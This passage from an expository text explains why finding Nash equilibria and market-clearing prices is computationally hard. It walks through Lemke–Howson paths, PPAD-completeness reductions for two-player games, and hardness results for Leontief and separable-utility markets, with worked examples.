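Economists and mathematicians were using such paths long before PPAD was named. Herbert Scarf's 1967 algorithm carries out the walk through doors in any number of dimensions. With n goods, the set of price lists is a simplex with n corners, and the algorithm cuts it into small simplices with n corners each. It colours each grid point by a price that the map lowers there. A door is now a face whose corners have n − 1 particular colours, and the walk goes from simplex to simplex through these doors until it reaches one with all n colours. For the price map described earlier, this gives approximate equilibrium prices, and for Nash's map it gives an approximate equilibrium of a game with any number of players. Scarf's algorithm uses f only by evaluating it at points, and Yannakakis notes that every method that does only this takes exponential time in the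 worst case.

The algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, explains it with a game in which the row player chooses among strategies 1 to 3 and the column player between 4 and 5:

| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

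A pair of mixed strategies has label j if pure strategy j either has probability zero or is a best reply to what the other player does. In an equilibrium, players only use best replies, so the equilibria are exactly the pairs that have all five labels. The algorithm moves between a finite number of special points, at which the row player's mix has three labels and the column player's has two:

| Row player's mix | Labels | Column player's mix | Labels |
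|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0) | 1, 5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | | |

The first line is an artificial starting point. It has all the labels, but its probabilities do not add up to 1, so it is not an equilibrium. From there, the algorithm gives up one label and tries to get it back. If it gives up label 2, the steps are as follows:

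1. The row player keeps labels 1 and 3. The only other point with both is (0, 1, 0), which brings in label 5. The column player already has label 5, so it is now a duplicate.
2. The column player drops 5 and keeps 4, which leads to (0, 1) and brings in label 3.
3. The row player drops 3 and keeps 1 and 5, which leads to (0, 3/5, 2/5) and brings in label 4.
4. The column player drops 4 and keeps 3, which leads to (1/3, 2/3) and brings in the missing label 2.

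All five labels are now present, so the pair (0, 3/5, 2/5) and (1/3, 2/3) is an equilibrium. The only free choice was which label to give up. After that, there is always exactly one duplicate label, so the path can only go forwards or backwards. It cannot revisit a point, so it must end at an equilibrium. This proves, without using Brouwer's theorem, that equilibria exist in two-player games, and it puts the problem of finding one in PPAD. The argument assumes that the game is nondegenerate, which means that a mix of k pure strategies never has more than k best replies. A tiny change to the payoffs can always ensure this.

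### How long the paths can be

For decades nobody knew whether the Lemke–Howson algorithm always runs in polynomial time. Savani and von Stengel (2004) proved in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* that it does not. They constructed games with d strategies for each player in which the path's length grows exponentially with d, whichever label the algorithm drops first.

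The longest paths in these d × d games take 4 steps for d = 2, 20 for d = 4 and 88 for d = 6. Adding one to each length gives every third Fibonacci number, starting 5, 21, 89. The shortest path grows in proportion to φ^(3d/4), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. By the formulas for these lengths, a 20 × 20 game takes between 3,192 and about 2.2 million steps, depending on the first label. For a 100 × 100 game, even the best first label gives a path of about 10¹⁶ steps.

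These games are easy to solve by another method, though. Their only equilibrium uses every strategy, and once we know which strategies an equilibrium uses, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. A program that tries sets of strategies could start with the full set and succeed at once. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, therefore also constructed games with d strategies for one player and 2d for the other, in random order. The second player uses only d of the 2d strategies in every equilibrium, and a program has to test about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ sets on average before it finds an equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson paths in these games are also exponentially long. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) gives another family of games on which both methods are slow.

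### The end of one particular path

There is almost certainly no shortcut to the equilibrium at the end of a long Lemke–Howson path, though the path's length alone does not prove this. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson can reach from its artificial starting point is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP, and few complexity theorists think that its hardest problems have fast algorithms.

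The reason is that END-OF-LINE becomes much harder if the answer must be the other end of the path that starts at 0ⁿ. Suppose each string describes the complete state of a computer's memory, S calculates the next state, and P calculates the previous one. Following the path then amounts to running the program, and the end of the path contains its output. The program must be able to run backwards, but any program with limited memory can be converted into one that can, using only moderately more memory. Finding the end of this path is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A proposed answer is also hard to check, because we can easily check that a string is the end of some path, but not that it is the end of the path that starts at 0ⁿ.

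To extend this to games, Goldberg and his co-authors had to allow for any choice of the label that the algorithm drops first. They put two copies of a hard game inside a larger game, so that whichever label is dropped, at least one copy does not contain it.

Goldberg and colleagues proved the same result for the tracing procedure, which the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten designed to select one equilibrium when a game has several. The procedure starts from a simple game with an obvious equilibrium and follows that equilibrium as the payoffs gradually change into those of the real game. To keep following it, the procedure sometimes has to change the payoffs back towards the simple game, and Goldberg and colleagues constructed games in which it reverses direction exponentially many times. Predicting which equilibrium the procedure selects is therefore apparently much harder than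 finding an arbitrary one.

### Why two dimensions are enough

To show that Sperner's problem is PPAD-complete, one draws an END-OF-LINE graph as a colouring, with a thin coloured strip for each path. Papadimitriou did this in three dimensions, where strips can pass over and under one another. In the plane they may have to cross, and three colours could meet at a crossing and create a false solution. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng removed the crossings by reconnecting the strips. Where two paths would cross, each turns aside and continues along the other's route, so they never touch. Finding an approximate fixed point is therefore PPAD-complete even on a square, although on a line repeated halving finds one quickly.

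Kontogiannis and colleagues place each vertex u of their eight-vertex example at the point (3u, 3u) and draw each edge horizontally and then vertically. The edge from 0 to 3 crosses the edge from 2 to 5, and the edge from 3 to 1 crosses the edge from 4 to 2. After the switches, the path from 0 ends at 5 instead of 1, the path from 4 ends at 1, and the vertices 2 and 3 lie on a loop. The ends of the paths are still 0, 1, 4 and 5.

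This is harmless for END-OF-LINE, where any end is a solution, but it breaks the proof of PSPACE-completeness, which depends on finding the end of one particular path. Goldberg and colleagues left open how hard the two-dimensional version of that problem is.

### Equilibria of positive index

The switches never turn the start of a path into an end, or an end into a start. This matters for the class PPADS, which Papadimitriou defined in the same paper as PPAD. Its defining problem takes the same input as END-OF-LINE, but the answer must be a sink, a vertex where a path stops. In the example, 1 and 5 are valid answers and 4 is not. Every sink is also a solution of END-OF-LINE, so PPADS contains PPAD. Nobody has shown that the two classes are equal, and proof techniques that treat the circuits as black boxes cannot show it.

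In a game, the corresponding distinction is the index, a sign that Lloyd Shapley attached to each equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game in 1974. In such a game, both players use the same number k of pure strategies in any one equilibrium. Let A′ and B′ be the two players' payoff tables, restricted to the strategies in use. If all payoffs are positive, then

index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sign(det A′ · det B′).

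Von Stengel's game has three equilibria. In one, the players choose strategies 1 and 4 with certainty. Its index is +1 because every equilibrium in pure strategies has index +1. To calculate the other two indices, we add 1 to every payoff, which makes all the payoffs positive without changing the equilibria. The equilibrium that the algorithm found above has determinants 15 and −17, so its index is also +1. The third, where the players mix in the proportions (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (2/3, 1/3), has determinants 12 and 11, so its index is −1.

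Shapley proved that every Lemke–Howson path joins two points of opposite index, if we give the artificial starting point the index −1. So from that point, the algorithm can only reach equilibria of index +1. In the example, giving up label 2 or 5 leads to the mixed equilibrium found above, and the other labels lead to the pure one. The indices of the equilibria add up to +1, so every nondegenerate game has at least one equilibrium of index +1.

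The index of an equilibrium is also related to how players behave near it. In Goldberg's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 8 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stags is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. In a third equilibrium, of index −1, each hunts a stag with probability 1/8. If that probability rises even slightly, hunting a stag becomes strictly better and the hunters move further away from the equilibrium. Under a broad class of adjustment processes, any isolated equilibrium that attracts nearby play must have index +1, although not every equilibrium of index +1 attracts nearby play. We can also make an isolated equilibrium the game's only equilibrium, by adding suitable strategies that are not worth using there, if and only if its index is positive.

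In September 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate two-player game is PPADS-complete. The problem is in PPADS because the equilibria of positive index are exactly the sinks of directed Lemke–Howson paths. To prove hardness, they start from a graph and build a map on the square whose fixed points have index +1 at sinks and −1 at sources. They then turn the map into a game, tracking the sign of a determinant at each stage. An ordinary reduction from END-OF-LINE would not have been enough, because it could swap the signs or create new equilibria.

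The input of this problem is just two payoff tables. Earlier PPADS-complete problems all had a circuit or a program in their input, and in 2019 Constantinos Daskalakis asked for a natural one without either. The result relies on a guarantee that the game is nondegenerate, which is hard to check. Without this guarantee, the problem remains PPADS-complete if degenerate equilibria also count as answers.

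## How a two-player game can encode any fixed-point problem

To prove that equilibria are as hard to find as fixed points, we need a fast way to turn a short program for any map f into a game whose equilibria give fixed points of f. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) gave such a translation for four-player games. Within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng found one for two-player games.

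### A game of imitation

A very simple game is enough if its size does not matter. Two players each choose a point in the cube [0,1]ᵈ, the first choosing x and the second choosing y. The first player's payoff is −|x − y|², and the second's is −|y − f(x)|². So the first player tries to match y, and the second tries to match f(x).

If the second player randomises with average ȳ, the first player's expected loss is |x − ȳ|² plus a term that does not depend on x. Her only best reply is therefore x = ȳ, so she does not randomise. The second player's only best reply to x is y = f(x), so in equilibrium x = y = f(x). The economists Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky used finite games of this kind, which they named imitation games, to prove Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

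To get a finite game, we can restrict both players to a grid with spacing h. The first player then only uses grid points nearest to ȳ, which are at most h√d/2 away from it. For the same reason, the second player only uses points within h√d/2 of the average of f(x). If f stretches distances by a factor of at most L, every point x that the first player uses satisfies

|x − f(x)| ≤ (1 + L)·h·√d.

Every equilibrium gives approximate fixed points, but the payoff table needs a row for each grid point. For a map of the square with L = 2, accuracy to ten decimal places takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ rows, which is far too many for a polynomial-time reduction.

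The game saves space by storing coordinates as probabilities. A player with only two actions, 0 and 1, can store the number 0.7316 by playing 1 with that probability, and storing more digits does not require more actions.

### From paths to a coloured cube

The journal version of the proof, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) under the same title, starts from END-OF-LINE and draws its graph inside a cube. For strings of n bits, they cut the cube into 2³⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ small cubelets and give each one of four colours. Each colour stands for a displacement, with α much smaller than the side of a cubelet:

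| Colour | Displacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | (α, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, α, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, α) |
| 0 | (−α, −α, −α) |

The map f moves the centre of each cubelet by the displacement assigned to its colour, and interpolates between the centres. The cubelets along the faces of the cube have colours whose displacements point inwards.

Most of the interior has colour 0. A line runs through it along the edges of the graph, inside a thin sheath of the other colours. Four cubelets surround each piece of the line, two of colour 3 and one each of colours 1 and 2. Since the sheath separates the line from colour 0, all four colours can meet only where the line starts or stops. The known start 0ⁿ does not count as a solution, because its end of the line lies in a corner of the cube where the faces already have colours 1, 2 and 3.

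The line never comes close to itself, and a small circuit can compute the colour of any cubelet. For example, if the cubelet lies where an edge from u to v would run, the circuit checks whether S(u) = v and P(v) = u. A point where all four colours meet therefore gives a solution to END-OF-LINE. The map f has fixed points only near such points, because no three of the four displacements can cancel.

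### Circuits with feedback

The next step is to express f in simple arithmetic. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, define a generalised circuit as a set of nodes and gates, where each node holds a number and each gate restricts the number at its output node. No two gates share an output node. If we rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, the gates are:

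| Gate | Output for inputs x and y |
|---|---|
| constant | a fixed number ζ |
| copy, scaled copy | x, or ζx with ζ at most 1 |
| sum | x + y, or 1 if that is smaller |
| difference | x − y, or 0 if that is larger |
| comparison | 1 if x is clearly less than y, 0 if x is clearly greater |
| and, or, not | the usual value if the inputs are 0 or 1 |

An ε-approximate solution gives every node a number such that each gate is correct to within ε. Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalised circuit may contain loops, so we cannot find the numbers by working from the inputs to the outputs. For example, a circuit might halve x, add 0.3 and copy the result back to x. To satisfy every gate exactly, x must equal x/2 + 0.3, so x = 0.6.

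The circuit for the coloured cube works in the same way, with three nodes that hold the coordinates of a point. It first finds the bits of each coordinate by repeated comparison and subtraction. For the coordinate 0.7, the first bit is 1 because 0.7 is more than 1/2, which leaves 0.2. The second bit is 0 because 0.2 is less than 1/4, and the third is 1 because 0.2 is more than 1/8. With eight cubelets along each side, the point is in the layer numbered 101 in binary, which runs from 0.625 to 0.75. Logic gates then compute the colour from these bits, and arithmetic gates add the corresponding displacement to the point. Copy gates feed the result back to the three original nodes, so all gates can be correct at once only if the displacement is almost zero.

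### A gate made of players

In the game, each node becomes a player with the actions 0 and 1, and the number at the node is the probability that this player chooses 1. The gate for addition has two input players with probabilities p₁ and p₂, an output player with probability p₃, and a helper. The output player gets 1 for choosing a different action from the helper and 0 for choosing the same one. The helper's payoffs are:

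| Helper's action | Payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the number of input players who choose 1 | p₁ + p₂ |
| 1 | 1 if the output player chooses 1, otherwise 0 | p₃ |

In every equilibrium, p₃ is the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 1. If p₃ were larger than p₁ + p₂, the helper would always choose 1. The output player would then always choose 0, so p₃ would be 0, which is not larger than p₁ + p₂. If p₃ were smaller than both p₁ + p₂ and 1, the helper would always choose 0. The output player would then always choose 1, so p₃ would be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is smaller than 1.

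For inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the output player chooses 1 with probability 0.7. She randomises only if both actions give her the same expected payoff, so the helper must choose each action half the time.

Most other gates only need a different payoff for the helper's action 0. For a scaled copy, this payoff is ζ when the single input player chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. For a constant, it is always ζ. A gate doesn't constrain its input players' own payoffs, so they can be the output players of other gates, and the gates can form loops.

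In the smallest loop, one player is both the input and the output. For the map f(x) = x/2 + 0.3, this gives an ordinary two-player game (the first player's payoff is listed first):

| | Helper plays 0 | Helper plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays 0 | 0, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Player plays 1 | 1, 0.8 | 0, 1 |

If the first player chooses 1 with probability p, the helper expects a payoff of 0.3 + p/2 from action 0 and p from action 1. By the same argument as before, these payoffs must be equal, so p = 0.6 in the only equilibrium.

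The gates also work approximately in an ε-well-supported equilibrium, where every action a player uses earns within ε of the best one. The argument above then gives the right sum to within ε. This condition is stricter than ε-approximate equilibrium, which allows players to use bad actions with small probability. But for two-player games, Chen and colleagues turn any ε²/8-approximate equilibrium into an ε-well-supported one by removing every action that earns at least ε/2 less than the best action and sharing its probability among the rest. The removed actions have a total probability of at most ε/4, since otherwise a player could gain more than ε²/8 by switching from them to the best action.

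### What happens at a tie

In a comparison gate, the helper's two actions earn x and y, and the output player gets 1 for copying the helper. If x equals y, the helper is indifferent, and the output can be any number between 0 and 1. Daskalakis and colleagues call such comparators "brittle". The circuit may therefore read meaningless bits and compute a meaningless colour if a coordinate is exactly on the boundary between two cubelets.

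No choice of payoffs can give the gate a fixed output at a tie. Suppose the gate outputs c = 1 when x is greater than 1/2 and c = 0 when x is 1/2 or less, and other gates feed 1 − c back into x. If c is 1, then x is 0 and c should be 0, while if c is 0, then x is 1 and c should be 1. The loop has no solution, but the game made from it must have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Similar loops rule out any other fixed output at a tie.

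The remedy is to evaluate the map at many nearby points and take the average. Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, use 41 values of each coordinate, spaced α apart, which makes 41³ = 68,921 points. The cluster is much smaller than a cubelet, so it meets at most one boundary in each direction. Comparisons fail in a zone around each boundary, but this zone is much narrower than α, so at most one of the 41 values of each coordinate can fall into it. Therefore at most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points, or about 7 per cent, can give meaningless results. All the others give the true colours of cubelets around a single grid point.

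In an equilibrium the average displacement is almost zero. The k reliable displacements must therefore sum to almost zero, apart from a remainder of at most about 5,043α in each coordinate that offsets the unreliable ones. This remainder is less than αk/5, because k is at least 63,878.

All four colours must then occur among the reliable points. Let k₀, k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the numbers of points with each colour. The coordinates of the total displacement are α(k₁ − k₀), α(k₂ − k₀) and α(k₃ − k₀). If colour 0 did not occur, another colour would occur at least k/3 times, and its coordinate would be too large. If colour 1 did not occur, the first coordinate would force k₀ below k/5. The other two coordinates would then force k₂ and k₃ below 2k/5, so the four numbers would add up to less than k. The same argument applies to colours 2 and 3. So all four colours meet at the nearby grid point, which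 gives a solution to END-OF-LINE.

### From many players to two

We now have a game with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. A table of payoffs for every combination of their actions would be exponentially long. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore let a few representatives act for all the players. A representative's pure strategy names one of the players she represents and an action for that player.

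A representative might neglect small players whose payoffs are low. To prevent this, the representatives play a second game in pairs, for a large stake M. Each representative numbers her small players, and one of the pair wins M from the other whenever they name the same number. As in matching pennies, both must name all the numbers almost equally often. The stake does not depend on which action a representative names for a small player, so only the gate payoffs affect that choice. To recover a small player's mixed strategy, we divide the probability of naming the player with each action by the total probability of naming that player.

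The number of representatives depends on the gates. In a gate that multiplies two numbers, the helper's payoff depends on both inputs, so the helper and the two inputs each need a different representative. The first proof needed four representatives. *Three-Player Games Are Hard* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, November 2005) reduced this to three, and Chen and Deng did the same independently.

Chen and Deng's hardness proof for two players came only weeks after the three-player results, although many researchers had expected the two-player problem to be easier. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium, zero-sum ones have fast algorithms, and the method of assigning small players to representatives did not seem to work with only two representatives. In early versions of their work, Daskalakis and his co-authors conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists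 for two players.

Goldberg traces the difference to the multiplication gate. The circuit for f only needs to multiply variables by constants, not by each other, so a helper's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour, and the neighbours need not act at the same time. One player can therefore act for all the nodes and the other for all the helpers.

In Chen and Deng's game, each player has K pairs of actions, one pair for each node or helper. Matching pairs transfer the stake M, and the gates add payoffs between 0 and 1. For the sum of nodes v₁ and v₂ at node v₃, with helper w, the extra payoffs of 1 are:

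| Player | Action | Earns 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| Second | (w, 1) | (v₁, 1) and (v₂, 1) |
| Second | (w, 0) | (v₃, 1) |
| First | (v₃, 1) | (w, 1) |
| First | (v₃, 0) | (w, 0) |

This is the same gate as before, except that the output player now copies the helper. Each pair has a total probability of about 1/K, so the number stored at a node is K times the probability of its action 1. The payoff tables have only 2K rows and 2K columns, and a computer can write them down in polynomial time.

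Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is also in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. Finding an approximate equilibrium with any fixed number of players is in PPAD too, so it reduces to the two-player problem. This reduction does not cover exact equilibria with three or more players.

### How accurate the equilibrium must be

The first two-player proof required an exponentially small error, ε = 2⁻⁴ⁿ/K, because a single probability had to store all n bits of a coordinate. This meant that moderately accurate equilibria could still have been easy to find. Chen and colleagues showed that they are not, unless all of PPAD is easy, by spreading the bits over many coordinates. They replaced the cube with a grid in about n/3 dimensions that has eight points along each side, so each coordinate stores three bits.

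The construction starts from a colouring of a square grid and repeatedly folds a long side into two shorter ones. A side of 20 points, for example, becomes a strip that winds back and forth through a rectangle of 10 by 7 points. Every solution on the folded grid gives a solution on the original. A full cluster of nearby points in n/3 dimensions would be exponentially large, so the circuit samples only a polynomial number of points along a diagonal.

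Finding an n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibrium of an n × n game is PPAD-complete for every constant c > 0. A fully polynomial approximation scheme would find ε-approximate equilibria in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. With ε = 1/n, it would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, so no such scheme exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness does not extend in this form to constant ε, for which a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm exists.

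This construction also stops working if the permitted error is too large. Without the gates, the game is zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players spread their probability evenly over the pairs. The gates can change a player's expected payoff by at most 1. Once all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than 1/(2n³) by deviating from uniform play. Uniform play is therefore a good approximate equilibrium by ordinary standards, but it contains no information about the fixed point.

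The Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some games. The simplex algorithm for linear programming has the same weakness, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had proved that one version of it runs in polynomial time on average after small random changes to any input. Many people asked whether the same was true of Lemke–Howson. Chen and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can solve these randomly changed games in average time polynomial in n and the inverse of the size of the noise, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. Such an algorithm would let us find an approximate equilibrium of any game by adding a little noise to its payoffs and solving the new game exactly.

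### How little structure is needed

A two-player game can still encode any fixed-point problem if it has to be symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and payoffs. Goldberg gives an old construction that turns any two-player game into a symmetric one. A constant is added to the payoffs to make them all positive, and each player chooses a role, row or column, and an action for that role. If they choose the same role, both get 0, and otherwise they play the original game. In any equilibrium, the players choose different roles with positive probability. For at least one assignment of the two roles, rescaling each player's probabilities for the actions in their role to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium of the original game.

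Another restriction limits how far the game is from zero-sum, measured by the rank of the matrix A + B, where A and B are the payoff tables. Zero-sum games have rank 0. A polynomial-time algorithm finds exact equilibria in games of rank 1, but Ruta Mehta proved in 2014 that finding them is PPAD-hard for rank 3. Her reduction starts from fixed-point problems on a square and needs no gates. Games of any fixed rank have a fully polynomial approximation scheme, so the difficulty for these games is in finding an exact equilibrium. This is consistent with the result of Chen and his co-authors, because the rank of their games can grow with the size of the circuit.

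We can also restrict the payoffs. In a win-lose game, every payoff is 0 or 1. Timothy Abbott, Daniel Kane and Paul Valiant had already reduced general two-player games to win-lose games in 2005, so finding an equilibrium in a win-lose game is also PPAD-hard. A game is k-sparse if no row or column of either payoff table has more than k non-zero entries. Chen and colleagues proved hardness for 10-sparse games with general payoffs, but 2-sparse win-lose games can be solved in polynomial time. Later work proved hardness for win-lose games with about log n non-zero entries per row and column.

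In February 2026, Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues closed the gap in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* by proving that finding an equilibrium of a 3-sparse win-lose game is PPAD-hard, even when an error of one over a polynomial in n is allowed. The proof starts from a game with many small players, each of whom interacts with at most two others and gets 0, 1 or 2 from each interaction. Large stakes, the usual way to make the two players spread their probability evenly, would add negative or very large payoffs, so the proof uses extra actions instead. Each player in the two-player game has n pairs of ordinary actions and n + 2 extra actions. For every pair of the opponent's ordinary actions, one of the extra actions gives a payoff of 8 against both actions in the pair. Players use all their extra actions in equilibrium, so these must have the same expected payoff, which is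 possible only if the opponent uses all the pairs equally often.

A row for an ordinary action has at most three non-zero payoffs, up to two from the small players' game and one from the extra actions. Batziou and colleagues then replace the payoffs of 2 and 8 step by step until only 0 and 1 remain, without giving any row a fourth non-zero entry. For constant ε, however, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of any game with fixed sparsity.

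## Why market prices are as hard to compute as Nash equilibria

Showing that market prices are also as hard to find as fixed points requires turning an arbitrary fixed-point problem, or a game that encodes it, into a market. Economists came close to doing this decades before anyone asked how long the computation takes.

### Markets can respond to prices in almost any way

Uzawa's derivation of Brouwer's theorem takes only a few lines. Given a continuous map f of the price simplex to itself, define

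z(p) = f(p) − λ(p)·p, where λ(p) = (p·f(p)) / (p·p).

This choice of λ gives p·z(p) = 0, so z satisfies Walras's law. Suppose p is an equilibrium, so zⱼ(p) ≤ 0 for every good j. By Walras's law, zⱼ(p) = 0 for each good with a positive price, so fⱼ(p) = λpⱼ. If pⱼ = 0, then fⱼ(p) cannot be positive, so it is zero and also equals λpⱼ. Hence f(p) = λp. The coordinates of f(p) and of p both add up to 1, so λ = 1 and p is a fixed point of f.

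For example, let f swap the prices of two goods. At prices (0.8, 0.2), the formula gives an excess demand of about (−0.18, 0.71), so good 2 is in short supply. The only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the only fixed point of f.

Uzawa's z obeys Walras's law, but it is not obvious that any group of traders would behave this way. Hugo Sonnenschein raised the question in 1972, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu answered it in 1974. Debreu's version of the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem applies to any continuous function z that depends only on relative prices and satisfies Walras's law. For n goods and any ε > 0, there is an exchange economy with n traders whose excess demand equals z wherever every scaled price is at least ε. The traders have ordinary continuous preferences, under which they always prefer more of a good and prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.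 The theorem has to leave out prices near zero because traders who always want more will demand huge amounts of a good that is almost free.

Neither result shows that prices are hard to compute. The input to a market problem is a list of traders, and a reduction has to write down this list in polynomial time. Uzawa starts from a formula for excess demand z and has no traders, so his argument only shows hardness for the artificial problem whose input is a program that calculates z. Debreu's theorem supplies traders, but their preferences depend on the values of z at all prices, and the theorem gives no short formula for them. A hardness proof needs traders with simple utility functions, whose demand a computer can easily calculate.

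### Traders who want fixed proportions

Traders with Leontief utilities want goods only in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes. Bruno Codenotti, Amin Saberi, Kasturi Varadarajan and Yinyu Ye proved in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* (2006) that an economy of such traders can represent any two-player game.

Let A be the row player's payoff table and B the column player's, with all payoffs positive. The economy has one good and one trader for every pure strategy, and each trader owns the entire one-unit supply of her good. For each unit of utility, the trader for row i needs Bᵢⱼ units of the good for each column j, and the trader for column j needs Aᵢⱼ units of the good for each row i.

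Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the utilities of row trader i and column trader j in a market equilibrium. The total demand for row good i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ, which cannot exceed 1. A trader has money only if her good has a positive price, and a good with a positive price sells out. So Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ equals 1 for every row with xᵢ > 0 and is at most 1 for all other rows. If we rescale y to add up to 1, this is Nash's condition for the row player, because all the rows she uses earn the same and no other row earns more. The same argument works for the columns.

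For an example, take the game with the strategies Top, Bottom, Left and Right from the discussion of Nash's map, and add 1 to every payoff to make them all positive. The market is:

| Trader | Needs for one unit of utility | Price of her good | Utility she reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 Left, 2 Right | 9 | 1/3 |
| Bottom | 2 Left, 1 Right | 8 | 1/3 |
| Left | 3 Top, 1 Bottom | 7 | 1/5 |
| Right | 1 Top, 2 Bottom | 10 | 2/5 |

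The first trader sells her good for 9, and a unit of utility costs her 7 + 2 × 10 = 27, so her utility is 9/27 = 1/3. The game's equilibrium probabilities are the traders' rescaled utilities, not the prices. They are (1/2, 1/2) for the rows and (1/3, 2/3) for the columns.

Every equilibrium of the game also comes from exactly one market equilibrium, up to the scale of prices. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard, so finding equilibrium prices for Leontief traders is PPAD-hard too. Other hardness results for games carry over. For example, it is NP-hard to tell whether one of these markets has more than one equilibrium.

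Market prices are hard to compute because traders' incomes depend on them. If Leontief buyers bring fixed amounts of money instead of goods, solving a convex program gives the prices.

### Separate utilities for each good

Leontief traders want goods in fixed proportions, but equilibrium prices are hard to compute even when traders value each good independently. Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved this in 2009 for separable piecewise-linear concave utilities. Such a utility is a sum of functions, one for each good, and each function is made of straight segments that get flatter. A trader might get 2 units of utility per kilo from the first half-kilo of rice and 1 per kilo after that. She can easily find her best bundle at given prices by buying segments in order of utility per unit of money, highest first, until her money runs out.

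To encode a game, Chen and his co-authors first needed prices that could represent numbers. A market with two traders shows how. The first owns one unit of good 1 and gets 2 units of utility per unit of good 1 and 1 per unit of good 2. The second owns one unit of good 2 and gets 1 unit of utility per unit of good 1 and 2 per unit of good 2. If good 1 costs more than twice as much as good 2, both traders want only good 2, so good 1 stays unsold. If good 1 costs less than half as much as good 2, good 2 stays unsold. At any ratio in between, both traders keep what they own and the market clears. The price ratio can therefore represent any number from 1/2 to 2, and extra traders with small endowments can make several such numbers depend on one another.

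In a Fisher market, buyers have fixed budgets and no goods of their own, so their incomes don't depend on prices. This simplifies the problem, but Chen and Teng, and independently Vijay Vazirani and Mihalis Yannakakis, proved that computing an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard with the same separable utilities. If the utilities are linear, polynomial-time algorithms can find exact equilibria.

Vazirani and Yannakakis also proved that finding an exact equilibrium with separable piecewise-linear utilities is in PPAD, for both Fisher and exchange markets, under mild conditions that guarantee existence. In a Fisher market, it is enough that every buyer has some good of which she always wants more. An important step is to show that some equilibrium has rational prices of moderate length. Suppose that we know which segments each buyer buys fully, partly or not at all. If we take the prices and the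 amounts spent on each segment as unknowns, all the conditions become linear:

- A buyer who buys the whole of a segment of length ℓ of good j spends ℓ·pⱼ on it.
- The amounts that a buyer spends add up to her budget.
- The amounts spent on a good in unit supply add up to its price.
- If a buyer buys parts of two segments, of goods j and k and with slopes s and s′, they must give equal utility per unit of money, so s·pₖ = s′·pⱼ.

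Jugal Garg, Ruta Mehta, Milind Sohoni and Vazirani later found an algorithm that follows a path to an exact equilibrium, much as Lemke–Howson does for games. This gives a direct proof that the problem is in PPAD.

### When a higher price raises demand

In *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2017), Chen, Dimitris Paparas and Yannakakis found that equilibrium prices are hard to compute in many kinds of exchange market for the same reason, which is that raising a good's price can increase total demand for it. A higher price usually lowers demand, but it also makes the good's owners richer, and they may want to keep much of it.

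Suppose that one trader owns a unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in the proportion 3 to 1, while another owns a unit of good 2 and wants them in the proportion 1 to 3. If r is the price of good 1 divided by that of good 2, the total demand for good 1 is

3r/(3r + 1) + 1/(r + 3).

At r = 1, demand for good 1 equals the one unit in supply. At r = 2 it is 1.06, and at r = 1/2 it is 0.89. So when good 1 is too expensive, it is also in short supply, and a rule that raises the prices of scarce goods moves prices further from the equilibrium at r = 1. In the only other equilibria, one of the goods is free.

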